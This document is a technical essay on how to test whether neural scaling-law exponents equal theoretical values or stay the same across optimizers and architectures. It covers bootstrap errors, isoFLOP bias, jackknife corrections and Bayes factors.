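The remedy is to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters. For a set of 20 runs, Kricheli and colleagues suggest training ten models at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 400. They also provide a test for checking a planned set of ratios before training. Of 24 published designs, 11 passed, including Hoffmann and colleagues', whose ratios run from 0.04 to 341. The data from a passing design can separate A from B reasonably well, but the estimates of either coefficient or of the exponents may still be imprecise.

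They also trained about 1,900 small models. In 97.3% of comparisons, fits to a grid that varied model size and data independently were better at predicting held-out runs than fits to twelve fixed ratios between 1 and 5. But on ten public collections of training results, sets of runs that varied size and data independently gave better predictions only about half the time. In one example from their own experiments, the fit to fixed ratios gave a = 0.36, while the fit to the grid gave a = 0.68 and an irreducible loss of zero, which can't be right for natural text. Varying the ratio is necessary to separate α from β, but it isn't sufficient.

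### Errors that a bootstrap misses

A bootstrap shows how much an estimate would vary with a different draw of similar runs. It can't detect an error that affects every run in the same way, and isoFLOP fits have several such errors.

In an isoFLOP fit, the researcher fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, takes its lowest point as the best model size, and then fits a line to the logarithms of best size and compute. The true curve is only approximately a parabola, and it is lopsided unless α and β are equal. Czech and colleagues show that the lopsidedness shifts the estimated best size by the same factor at every budget, which makes the forecast wrong but leaves the exponent correct. The same happens if the sampled sizes are always, say, three times too large.

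The exponent is biased when the mismatch changes with compute, for instance if the sampled sizes are well centred at small budgets and increasingly off-centre at large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues' nine budgets cover a 500-fold range of compute. If the estimated best size were right at the smallest budget and 10% too high at the largest, with a steady drift in between, a would be too high by 0.015. A bootstrap wouldn't reveal this bias, which is almost one standard error in the replication.

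Czech and colleagues see signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek. For Llama 3, the isoFLOP method gave an optimal number of training tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit to the same data did. They estimate that using the higher number would waste 6.5% of the compute for the largest model, worth about $1.4 million. The two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve had no clear minimum. But even in ideal conditions, the isoFLOP method's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of direct fits, so it would need about eight times as many runs for the same precision.

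Mistakes in the parameter counts can also affect every run. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' reported model sizes differ by up to 15.2% from the sizes implied by their architectures. Refitting with the recalculated sizes barely changed the results. The team then deliberately multiplied every size by the same number, which changed A but had little effect on α. Adding the same number to every size distorted the fit much more, because it changes small models' sizes by a larger proportion. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no clear trend.

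For example, with β held at 0.366, those two values of α would give a = 0.65 and a = 0.43. The distortions are extreme because the smallest model has only 42 million parameters, but something similar happens in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues cite another analysis in which α rose from 0.135 to 0.366 when the researchers included the embedding parameters, which represent tokens. Anyone making an exact claim about α therefore needs to define "parameter".

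A bootstrap also underestimates the error if it treats related measurements as independent. The 1,500 points in Hoffmann and colleagues' first analysis come from far fewer training runs, and neighbouring points on one run's curve share random error. If the errors of ten measurements from one run have a pairwise correlation of 0.9, their average is only about as precise as that of 1.1 independent measurements. The bootstrap should therefore resample whole runs, with all of their points.

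Finally, the estimate depends on the assumed noise and on which runs the researcher includes. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 Chinchilla runs that used less than 10^21 FLOPs. They got a = 0.567 assuming noise of constant size in the loss, and 0.557 assuming it in the logarithm of the loss. This difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the gap between either value and the replication's 0.513. The restriction to smaller runs may explain that gap. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at higher compute than a single power law would predict, so a fit to smaller runs should give a higher exponent.

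This matters for the test of α = β. If the fit to the smaller runs also has a standard error of 0.018, its lower estimate of 0.557 counts against equality by about 29 to 1 with t = 0.05. The support for equality in the earlier table is therefore fragile. If a does change with compute, "a is exactly 1/2" has no definite meaning unless the compute range is specified. All of these estimates are still far below 0.74, so the advice to train smaller models on more data doesn't depend on the test's outcome.

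Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Stringer and colleagues argued that the response of a mouse's visual cortex to natural images varies smoothly with the image only if a power-law exponent is above 1, and they found an average slightly above 1. In *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis*, Davidovich and Roudi (2022) reanalysed the seven recordings with three noise models and several fitting ranges. The estimated exponent and its apparent uncertainty depended on the noise model, the fitting range and the recording, and they concluded that the data couldn't show whether the exponent was above or below 1. In simulations with a true exponent of 0.96, the wrong noise model sometimes gave estimates above 1. For simpler images that varied in only eight dimensions, the theoretical threshold for a smooth response was 1.25, and the estimates were well above it under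 every noise model.

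## Does a measured exponent equal the value a theory predicts?

Two theories published in 2026 differ on how fast loss falls with training data. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 1/3 for almost any text, while Cagnetta and colleagues predict 0.185 for one dataset and 0.141 for another. Even a rough measurement could distinguish these predictions, but showing that an exponent is exactly 1/3 takes a much more precise one.

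### One third from the softmax

The value of 1/3 comes from a toy model. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu, Gore and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer "student" network to copy the outputs of a fixed "teacher". If the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the student has to make its own outputs just as sharp, mainly by growing its weights.

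Let b be the sharpness of the student's outputs. Once b is large, but still far below the teacher's, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/b and its slope to 1/b². Gradient descent changes b at a rate proportional to the slope, so learning slows down as the outputs get sharper:

$$\frac{db}{d\tau}\propto\frac{1}{b^2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad b\propto\tau^{1/3}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L\propto\frac1b\propto\tau^{-1/3}$$

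Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) used so far. If training uses each token only once, τ is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens D, so the loss should also fall as D^(−1/3).

Liu and Gore combine this with two mechanisms for model size. A model represents more features than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the resulting error is proportional to 1/width. Its layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth. With width m and depth ℓ, the law is

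$$L=\frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}}+\frac{c_m}{m}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell}+E$$

A model with width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. The best shape for a given N has a constant ratio of width to depth, so both grow as N^(1/3) and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). On this view, changing the data or the architecture changes the coefficients but not the exponents.

### An exponent calculated from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues first estimate how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). This β describes the text and isn't the data exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Each correlation measured from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P, so correlations weaker than this can't be detected. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest useful distance, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).

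Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). Substituting the longest useful distance for n gives the data exponent:

$$\alpha_D=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}$$

This assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within that distance, so the distance itself is the bottleneck.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted α_D of 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141 ± 0.025. Counting long contexts directly is infeasible, so γ was estimated from the losses of trained models. The prediction is therefore not fully independent of the training runs, although different architectures gave similar values of γ.

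They then trained models on different amounts of each dataset and measured the exponent directly. For WikiText, the 95% interval was 0.147 to 0.161. For TinyStories, the first eight points gave 0.173 to 0.185, but all twelve gave 0.149 to 0.175. The theory should fail when the useful distance approaches the model's maximum context length, which is a reason to leave out the largest datasets, but doing so affects the test. For example, with a slab width of t = 0.1 and allowing for errors in both the prediction and the measurement, the TinyStories data favour the predicted value by 6.9 to 1 with eight points and 2.1 to 1 with twelve. For WikiText, the ratio is only 3.6 to 1, mainly because the prediction is imprecise.

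### Can both theories be right?

Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different stages of training. Early on, the model's outputs are fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the outputs become peaked and the exponent rises to 1/3.

Testing this requires a way to tell which stage a model is in without using its exponent. Liu and colleagues offer a rough criterion based on the numbers that enter the softmax, which they treat as random draws from a normal distribution. They estimate that the peaked stage begins when the standard deviation of these numbers exceeds √(2 ln V), where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This threshold is about 4.55 for the vocabulary they consider. Matching Hoffmann and colleagues' irreducible loss of 1.69 would require a standard deviation of 6.87, so they conclude that language modelling belongs in the peaked stage. The reconciliation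 would gain support if the same calculation put the TinyStories and WikiText models in the flat stage.

The two teams also studied different exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues trained for at least eight passes over each dataset, so the amount of distinct text limited the loss. Liu and Gore's argument is about how loss falls with the number of training steps when each token appears once. The exponent for distinct text could be 0.185 while the exponent for steps is 1/3.

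Another difference is that Cagnetta and colleagues seem to have fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, without subtracting an irreducible part. In an invented example, the loss falls from 3.00 to 1.28 when the data grow a hundredfold, which gives an exponent of 0.185. If the irreducible part were 0.8, the exponent for the rest would be 0.33. But an irreducible loss that large should bend the learning curves, and Cagnetta and colleagues report a straight power law over a broad range. Subtracting it would also change γ, and therefore the prediction.

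### Testing "broadly consistent"

Liu and Gore mostly fit their law with the exponents fixed at the theoretical values. As supporting evidence, they also let the exponents vary when fitting 235 of the Chinchilla runs and 324 runs from Farseer, another team's family of models whose width and depth grow in proportion. They describe the results as "broadly consistent" with the theory.

The p-values and Bayes factors below are illustrative and treat the published uncertainties as standard errors. The slabs for width and depth are wider because their predicted exponents are three times as large.

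| Exponent | Free estimate | Theory | p-value | Slab widths t | BF01 at each width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, width | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 0.35, 0.83, 1.6 |
| Chinchilla, depth | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.1, 0.5, 1 | 1.1, 2.7, 5.0 |
| Chinchilla, data | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.03, 0.1, 1 | 2.6, 8.1, 80 |
| Farseer, parameters | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 1/3 | 0.0009 | 0.03, 0.1, 1 | 0.021, 0.041, 0.39 |
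| Farseer, data | 0.349 ± 0.009 | 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.03, 0.1, 1 | 0.87, 2.5, 24 |

The width exponent differs significantly from 1, but the Bayes factor gives only weak evidence against the claim that it equals 1. With a normal slab centred on 1, that evidence is never stronger than 2.9 to 1, and the Bayes factor starts to favour the claim when the slab's standard deviation, t, reaches about 0.61. A slab that wide gives a 5% chance that the exponent is negative. Most reasonable slabs are narrower, so the evidence under them is still against the claim.

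The Farseer parameter exponent is a bigger problem for the theory. The evidence against a value of exactly 1/3 is about 47 to 1 with t = 0.03 and 24 to 1 with t = 0.1. It is still 2.6 to 1 with t = 1, which puts more than half of its probability on exponents below zero or above one. If the claim is exact and the standard error is right, it is hard to defend calling this result "broadly consistent" with the theory.

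The two sets of runs are also consistent with each other. If the width exponent were 0.87 and the depth exponent 0.97, the loss of the best-shaped models would fall with parameters as N^(−0.30), which is the exponent the Farseer runs gave. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the uncertainties in the Chinchilla exponents make the 0.30 uncertain by about 0.02.

The Chinchilla estimate of the data exponent gives the claim moderate support, about 8 to 1 with t = 0.1. The Farseer estimate adds little evidence for or against the claim unless the slab is very wide.

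An equivalence test is a fairer way to assess a claim qualified by a word like "broadly". Liu and Gore call 0.28 "close to 1/3", which implies a margin of at least 0.053. All three estimates in the table with a predicted value of 1/3 pass at that margin, though Farseer's parameter exponent barely does. The width and depth estimates both fail at the same proportional margin, 0.16, because the width estimate is too low and the depth estimate is too imprecise.

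A margin of 0.053 excludes 0.185 but is far too wide for forecasting, because an error of that size changes the predicted loss term by about 28% over a hundredfold extrapolation. The margin also comes from a remark about published results, so nobody set it in advance.

Some of the other evidence can't be tested in this way. Free fits to four Pythia models, a family of openly released language models, gave time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37, without standard errors. Liu and Gore also found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.51 for Chinchilla and C^0.52 for Farseer, where the theory predicts C^0.5. But they found the best sizes from curves with exponents already set to 1/3, so this is only a partial check.

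### Rounding

Two decimal places are too few to test whether an exponent equals 1/3. An estimate reported as 0.34 ± 0.01 could be anything from 0.335 to 0.345, with a standard error between 0.005 and 0.015. With t = 0.1, the Bayes factor in favor of 1/3 (BF01) for the Chinchilla data exponent could therefore be anywhere from 1.3 to 19.

Rounding matters more for Farseer's parameter exponent. The data would favour 1/3 by 1.2 to 1 if the unrounded values were 0.305 and 0.015, but would count against it by more than 100 billion to 1 if they were 0.295 and 0.005. Reporting one more digit of each value would remove most of this uncertainty.

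### Standard errors chosen to be small

Liu and Gore left out some runs because their law applies only to well-trained models. For Chinchilla, they tried removing from 0 to 40 of the runs with the least data, in steps of five. They chose to remove ten because that minimised the average standard error of the fitted parameters. For Farseer, they removed the runs with the highest loss instead, and used the same rule to choose how many to drop, which was 80 of 404.

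They reason that removing too few runs leaves in some that violate the law, while removing too many throws away useful data, and that both increase the errors. This is plausible, but the rule causes problems when the fit is used to test the theory. A fitting program calculates standard errors partly from how far the runs lie from the curve, so choosing the subset with the smallest errors tends to understate the real uncertainty. They also chose the cut-offs with the exponents fixed at their theoretical values. The rule therefore favours runs that the theory fits well, and the fits that leave the exponents free use those same runs.

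The average also depends on the units. The data coefficient is about 1,084 with an error of 11, while the irreducible loss has an error of 0.006 and so has almost no influence on the cut-off. If Liu and Gore had counted tokens in billions, the data coefficient and its error would have been a thousand times smaller, and the rule might have given a different number of runs.

Besiroglu and colleagues bootstrapped largely the same Chinchilla runs as Liu and Gore and got a standard error of about 0.02 for the data exponent. That is twice Liu and Gore's, even though Liu and Gore's free fit has seven parameters instead of five. With t = 0.1 and the reported standard error, the evidence from Farseer is 24 to 1 against a parameter exponent of exactly 1/3. If the true standard error were also twice the reported one, the evidence would be 1.3 to 1 in favour of 1/3. So the strongest result against the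 theory depends on a standard error that may be too small.

Reporting the free exponents at every cut-off would help. Better still, the researchers could choose the cut-off using a separate measurement, such as how peaked the model's outputs are, and bootstrap the whole procedure, including that choice.

### A law that holds only in the limit

Liu and Gore can reply that their law is asymptotic. It becomes accurate for large, well-trained models, and they expect smaller corrections at any finite size. An estimated exponent of 0.30 could then be compatible with a limit of 1/3.

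Such deviations occur in the toy model. With a very sharp teacher, Liu and colleagues found that the loss fell as b^(−1.15) instead of b^(−1), and its slope as b^(−2.26) instead of b^(−2). These values imply a time exponent of about 0.353. The standard error on 2.26 was 0.01, so an exact test would reject the theoretical value of 2, even though the theory came from this model. The fitted values moved closer to the theoretical ones as the teacher got sharper.

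This reply changes the claim from "the exponent over these runs is exactly 1/3" to "the exponent approaches 1/3." Under the theory, the original claim should be slightly false. The new claim may be true, but no finite set of runs can refute it unless the theory also predicts the size of the deviation at a given scale.

A Bayesian can represent the second claim by replacing the spike with a narrow bell curve around 1/3. For Farseer's parameter exponent, again with t = 0.1, the evidence against the claim is 24 to 1 with the spike but only 2.1 to 1 with a bell curve whose standard deviation is 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the evidence favours the claim by 1.6 to 1. The toy model's deviation is about 0.02, so allowing that much isn't absurd, but the analyst has to choose the allowance before seeing the estimate.

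The direction of the deviation matters too. In the toy model, the corrections push the time exponent above 1/3, and both free estimates of the data exponent, 0.34 and 0.349, are also above 1/3. The softmax correction can't explain why the parameter exponent came out below 1/3, because that exponent depends on the mechanisms for width and depth.

### Seven optimizers

The original derivation assumed that training follows the gradient directly, as plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does on average. Language-model developers usually use adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each step. *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) tested seven optimizers on a single softmax layer with 128 possible answers. Liu and Gore are among its coauthors.

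The loss has two parts, one that arises because the student's outputs aren't sharp enough and one that arises because its weights don't point in the same direction as the teacher's. Under SGD, both parts fell during training as power laws with exponents close to 1/3. Under Adam, the exponents were 0.48 and 0.08, so no single power law described the run.

But a developer usually cares about the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of data, after tuning the learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step). A higher learning rate sharpens the outputs faster but leaves the weights less well aligned. If r and q are the exponents of the sharpness and alignment parts, the best compromise gives

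$$\alpha_D=\frac{2r+q}{3}$$

The theory also predicts that 2r + q = 1 for every optimizer, so α_D should be 1/3. For Adam, the measured exponents give 2r + q = 1.04, so α_D is 0.35.

Direct measurements gave exponents between 0.332 and 0.341 for six of the seven optimizers. The exception was SignGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient. Its exponent was 0.315 when the batch size was tuned along with the learning rate, but only 0.188 when the batch size was fixed at 64.

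SGD's measured exponent was 0.341 ± 0.001. The 0.001 is the spread across four overlapping fitting ranges, not an ordinary standard error, so the result is weaker evidence against 1/3 than it appears. Lee and colleagues traced the excess over 1/3 to a correction in the sharpness part of the loss and showed that this correction shrinks as the weights grow. Much longer SGD runs gave 0.334 ± 0.006, which agrees with their explanation but isn't precise enough to rule out an exponent that stays at 0.341.

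An asymptotic claim can become testable in this way because the theory specifies the source of the deviation and predicts that it will shrink, and researchers can check both. The Farseer result still lacks such an explanation.

In the toy model, the exponent also depends on the data. It is 1/3 only if enough examples lie close to the boundary between two answers. If examples instead become rarer toward the boundary, with a density proportional to their distance from it, the theoretical exponent is 1/2. Lee and colleagues didn't test multi-layer networks or language models, and they used no weight decay, a common technique that limits the growth of the weights. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, by a separate group (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026), also derives 1/3 for SGD in this type of model. This makes an error in the derivation less likely,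 but it doesn't show that the toy model describes a language model.

### Predictions made before and after the data

The published estimates came before the theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that signs of the one-third law may have been in the literature for nearly a decade. They point out that a 2017 paper reported exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, and that Hoffmann and colleagues reported 0.28.

Explaining a known result is weaker evidence for a theory than predicting a new one, because researchers tend to drop explanations that give the wrong number. Liu and colleagues criticize similar earlier work for failing to explain the small exponent seen in practice, so the known value helped determine which mechanism looked promising.

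The derivation leaves little room for adjustment, because 1/3 follows from assuming a softmax, a peaked distribution and gradient descent, without any fitted number. The Bayes factor for exactly 1/3 is the same whether the data came before or after the derivation. The order should instead affect how much prior probability 1/3 deserves, since nobody had singled it out in advance.

The depth exponent left more room to fit the prediction to the data. The theory allowed an exponent of 3 if successive layers approximate one smooth transformation, or 1 if their errors average out, and Liu and Gore chose 1 because it fitted existing models. We can account for this choice by splitting the spike equally between 1 and 3. The Chinchilla estimate of 0.97 is incompatible with 3, so the half of the spike at 3 adds no support for the theory, and with t = 0.5 the Bayes factor falls from 2.7 to 1.3.

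In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.095, which doesn't fit the predicted value. Liu and colleagues suggest that the estimate was too low because the fit assumed no irreducible loss. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the result was known. Refitting the original data with irreducible loss as a free parameter would test it.

Both theories make predictions that don't require fitting existing data. Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay the same in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula predicts an exponent for any text with measured statistics. A researcher could pick a new dataset and publish its predicted exponent and the rule for excluding runs before training models on it, some with a single pass over the data and others with repeated passes.

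Such an experiment wouldn't need to be very precise to distinguish the theories. Suppose the formula again predicted 0.185 ± 0.013 and the single-pass runs gave 1/3 with a standard error of 0.03. The data would favour 1/3 over the formula's value by about 30,000 to 1, but they would favour exactly 1/3 over a slab with t = 0.1 by only 3.5 to 1.

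## Do different optimizers, architectures and datasets share one exponent?

A new training method can lower the coefficient of a scaling law or raise its exponent. At large scale, a better exponent is worth far more. Suppose the reducible loss falls with compute as $a_1C^{-\gamma_1}$ under the old method and as $a_2C^{-\gamma_2}$ under the new one. To match what the new method achieves with compute C, the old method needs M times as much:

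$$M=\left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/\gamma_1}C^{(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)/\gamma_1}$$

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the saving, M, is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is higher, M grows with scale.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, describe a training method for which M is 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs. They believe the method improves the exponent, and project that M will reach 2.7 at 10^25 FLOPs. If the method improves only the coefficient, M will still be 1.6 at that scale.

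### Three tests of equal exponents

The simplest way to test whether two exponents differ is to bootstrap the difference between them. The researcher resamples the runs many times, refits both laws each time, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as an approximate confidence interval. If both methods used the same model sizes and amounts of data, it's better to resample matching runs as pairs, because errors that affect both methods equally then cancel.

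In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) divide one loss by another and fit a power law to the ratio. Its exponent is the difference between the two losses' exponents. They recommend interpreting this difference only if it is significant at the 5% level in a bootstrap test. They mainly compare kinds of test text, but the same calculation can compare training methods.

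Their formula has no term for irreducible loss, which can make equal exponents look different. Suppose the irreducible loss is 1.8 and two methods have reducible losses of 1.0 and 0.9. The ratio of their total losses is 2.8/2.7, or 1.037. After both reducible losses have halved, the ratio is 2.3/2.25, or 1.022. The worse method seems to be catching up, although its exponent is the same. With enough data, the apparent difference in exponents would be statistically significant in their test.

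To show that the exponents are equal, the researcher needs an equivalence margin, which can come from M. If M may change by at most a factor of m while compute grows by a factor of r, the margin is roughly

$$|\delta|<\gamma\,\frac{\ln m}{\ln r}$$

Allowing M to change by 10% over a hundredfold range gives a margin of about 2% of the exponent, or 0.003 for an exponent of 0.15.

The second test is a nested F-test, which compares a fit with shared exponents to a fit with separate ones. Let RSS₀ and RSS₁ be their sums of squared errors, n the total number of runs, k the number of parameters in the separate fit, and q the number of parameters that sharing removes. Then

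$$F=\frac{(RSS_0-RSS_1)/q}{RSS_1/(n-k)}$$

If the exponents are equal, F should be around 1. For example, five optimizers with 28 runs each give n = 140. If all five share one irreducible loss but have their own coefficients and exponents, k is 21. Sharing α and β removes eight parameters. The 5% threshold for F is then about 2.0, so the test rejects equality if sharing the exponents raises the sum of squared errors by more than about 14%.

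The F-test accounts for how parameters compensate for each other, but it assumes that the formula is correct and that the errors are independent with constant variance. If the formula is slightly wrong, separate exponents may fit better only because they make up for the mistake. Like any significance test, the F-test can't confirm that the exponents are equal.

A Bayes factor can measure support for the claim that two exponents are equal. The researcher puts a spike at δ = 0, where δ is the difference between the exponents, and a bell-curve slab of width t around it, then uses the same formula as for a single exponent. In that formula, z is the estimated difference divided by its standard error, which is $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$ if the two estimates are independent. The slab has to describe how much exponents differ between methods when they do differ. None of the five studies in this section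 bases its comparison on a Bayes factor, so the Bayes factors below are illustrations.

### Five optimizers, fitted separately

Volkova and colleagues compared AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, with four newer ones. They trained two families of models, OLMo and LLaMa, with about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and between 30 and 200 tokens per parameter. These are the exponents and irreducible losses from their separate fits, in order of α:

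| Optimizer | α | β | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 0.44 ± 0.05 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |
| Muon | 0.40 ± 0.01 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
| Scion | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |

AdamW's α is 0.15 higher than Scion's. If the ± values were standard errors, the difference would be 3.5 standard errors, and most researchers would conclude that the optimizers have different exponents.

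But each ± value is the standard deviation of the estimates Volkova and colleagues got by removing one run at a time and refitting the law to the rest. These aren't standard errors, because any two of the fits share nearly all their runs and so differ much less than fits to two new sets of runs would.

An ordinary average shows how large the effect is. Removing one of n numbers moves their average by that number's distance from the average, divided by n − 1. The averages with one number left out therefore have a standard deviation of σ/(n − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the numbers themselves. The standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times larger. The jackknife, a standard method for estimating errors from leave-one-out fits, applies the same correction to other estimates:

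$$s=\sqrt{n-1}\times SD(\text{leave-one-out estimates})$$

Volkova and colleagues don't state n, but their appendix lists seven OLMo sizes and six LLaMa sizes. With four token-to-parameter ratios, that makes 28 or 24 runs per optimizer. Five optimizers would then need 260 runs, which fits their total of "over 250". They don't say which family the separate fits come from, but it makes little difference:

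| Treatment of the ± values | Standard error of the difference | z | p-value | BF01, t = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken as standard errors | 0.042 | 3.5 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |
| Jackknife, 24 runs | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 1.06 |
| Jackknife, 28 runs | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.06 |

Without the correction, the data seem to count against equal exponents by 78 to 1. With it, the Bayes factor is 1.06, which is almost no evidence for or against equality, because the standard error is larger than the differences the slab allows for.

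The corrected errors are rough because the jackknife works well when removing a run changes the fit only a little, and some of these fits are unstable. For example, Shampoo's estimate of B is 96 ± 973. The corrected errors may also overstate the uncertainty in differences between optimizers. If they were right and independent, five α values would be this close together only about 4% of the time. The optimizers probably share some errors because their runs use the same sizes and text. A bootstrap that resampled matching runs together would better estimate the uncertainty in these differences.

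Even so, there is good reason to distrust the differences in α. All five optimizers learned from the same text, so their irreducible loss should be about the same. Yet the fitted values of E range from 1.80 to 2.11, and the optimizers with higher E also have higher α. Overestimating E makes the fitted exponent too high, so we'd expect this pattern if the fits split nearly the same loss differently between E and the power-law term.

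For a model with 355 million parameters and 100 tokens per parameter, for example, AdamW's fit gives a parameter term of 0.32, a data term of 0.11 and an irreducible loss of 2.11. Scion's fit gives 0.56, 0.17 and 1.80. The totals are 2.54 and 2.53, although rounding in the published values could change either by several hundredths.

### What sharing the exponents shows

The instability led Volkova and colleagues to propose a law with shared exponents:

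$$L=\frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}+E$$

They fit A, B, α, β and E to the AdamW runs alone, then hold these values fixed and fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each of the other optimizers. A ρ_D of 2 means the optimizer gets as much out of one token as AdamW gets out of two.

The estimates of ρ_N lie between 0.95 and 1.02, so the optimizers use parameters about equally well. The estimates of ρ_D range from 1.16 for Shampoo on LLaMa to 2.57 for SOAP on OLMo. Under this law, the newer optimizers save data, and the proportion saved is assumed to be constant at every scale. Because α and β are fixed at AdamW's values, the fit can't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

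Volkova and colleagues fitted the shared law and a separate law for each optimizer to models with fewer than a billion parameters, then predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. For every optimizer, the shared law had less than half the squared error of the separate fit. This is a good reason to use the shared law for forecasting, but it isn't strong evidence that the exponents are equal, since a slightly false constraint can still improve predictions and the test covered only one larger model size.

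The shared law fits the existing runs much worse than the separate fits do. Its errors are about 3 to 6 times those of the separate LLaMa fits and more than 20 times those of the OLMo fits. If both sets of errors are mean squared errors, they allow a rough F-test. For each optimizer, the shared law fixes three parameters (α, β and E) that the separate fit leaves free. The 5% threshold for F is about 3, and F is between 14 and 33 if the separate fits are for LLaMa and between about 160 and 200 if they are for OLMo.

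The seemingly decisive rejection of equal exponents comes from an unfair test, which treats AdamW's estimates as exact even though the corrected standard error for its α is about 0.15. Other values of α, β and E might fit AdamW nearly as well and the other optimizers much better. Volkova and colleagues have the runs for a proper test, which would fit all five optimizers together with common exponents and compare the result with a fit in which only E is common.

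They also fitted a version for OLMo that replaces the number of tokens with training time in seconds. Its errors were about 0.8 to 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, close to those of the separate fits and about a tenth or less of the shared law's errors with tokens. How well shared exponents fit the same runs can therefore depend on what the second term measures.

Their theoretical analysis doesn't support equal exponents either. In the simple quadratic problem they study, the optimization exponent is 1 higher for accelerated gradient descent than for ordinary gradient descent. To reconcile this with the shared law, they assume that a further transformation links the theoretical loss to the measured loss, and choose its power to make the exponents match. Without an independent reason for that transformation, the same step could reconcile any two exponents.

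### Three claims that exponents change

Other researchers report that exponents do change. Chen and colleagues report this for changes in architecture. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) reports it for changes of optimizer in a simplified model. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for changes in training text, using more than 2,000 models and a collection of 23 datasets called QualityPajama.

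| Study | Irreducible loss | Range of scale | Evidence against equal exponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Fitted to the standard transformer and reused for every variant | 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs, plus one larger run | Rising compute savings and small standard errors, but no formal test in the main comparison |
| Ramani and Jain | None in the formula | 200 to 5,000 random features | Separate 95% intervals that don't overlap, but no test of the difference |
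| Ardalani and colleagues | Fitted separately for each dataset | For filtered text, 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 40 billion tokens | Differences between fitted values, with no test in the main comparison |

### Model growth and boundary operators

Chen and colleagues tested two changes to the transformer, the standard language-model design. The first, model growth, starts training with a shallower model and adds layers partway through. The second, a boundary operator, rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an earlier group, which helps the deeper layers contribute.

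They measured M by finding how much compute the standard transformer would need to reach each variant's loss. With the boundary operator alone, M rose from 1.12 at 10^18 FLOPs to 1.25 at 10^20. With the operator and growth combined, it rose from 1.30 to 1.55. These values come from interpolating between measured losses, so they hardly depend on the irreducible loss, which is a major advantage over comparing fitted exponents.

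A rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold range implies an exponent about 4% higher. If the standard exponent is 0.15, the difference is 0.006. Chen and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001 for their slopes. If both standard errors are 0.001 and the slab has t = 0.01, the data favor unequal exponents over equal ones by about 850 to 1.

This ignores errors in tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately and found that retuning the remaining settings could change M by up to 3%. A change of that size at one end of the range would shift the exponent by about 0.001. Treating that shift as an additional standard error reduces the evidence to about 50:1, which is still strong. For the boundary operator alone, the implied difference is about 0.004, and the evidence falls from 3.8:1 to 1.5:1.

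Poor tuning can also hide a difference in exponents. When Chen and colleagues trained the boundary-operator model with the standard transformer's settings, its exponent advantage disappeared. A comparison that uses one method's settings for every method may therefore show equal exponents even when careful tuning would show different ones.

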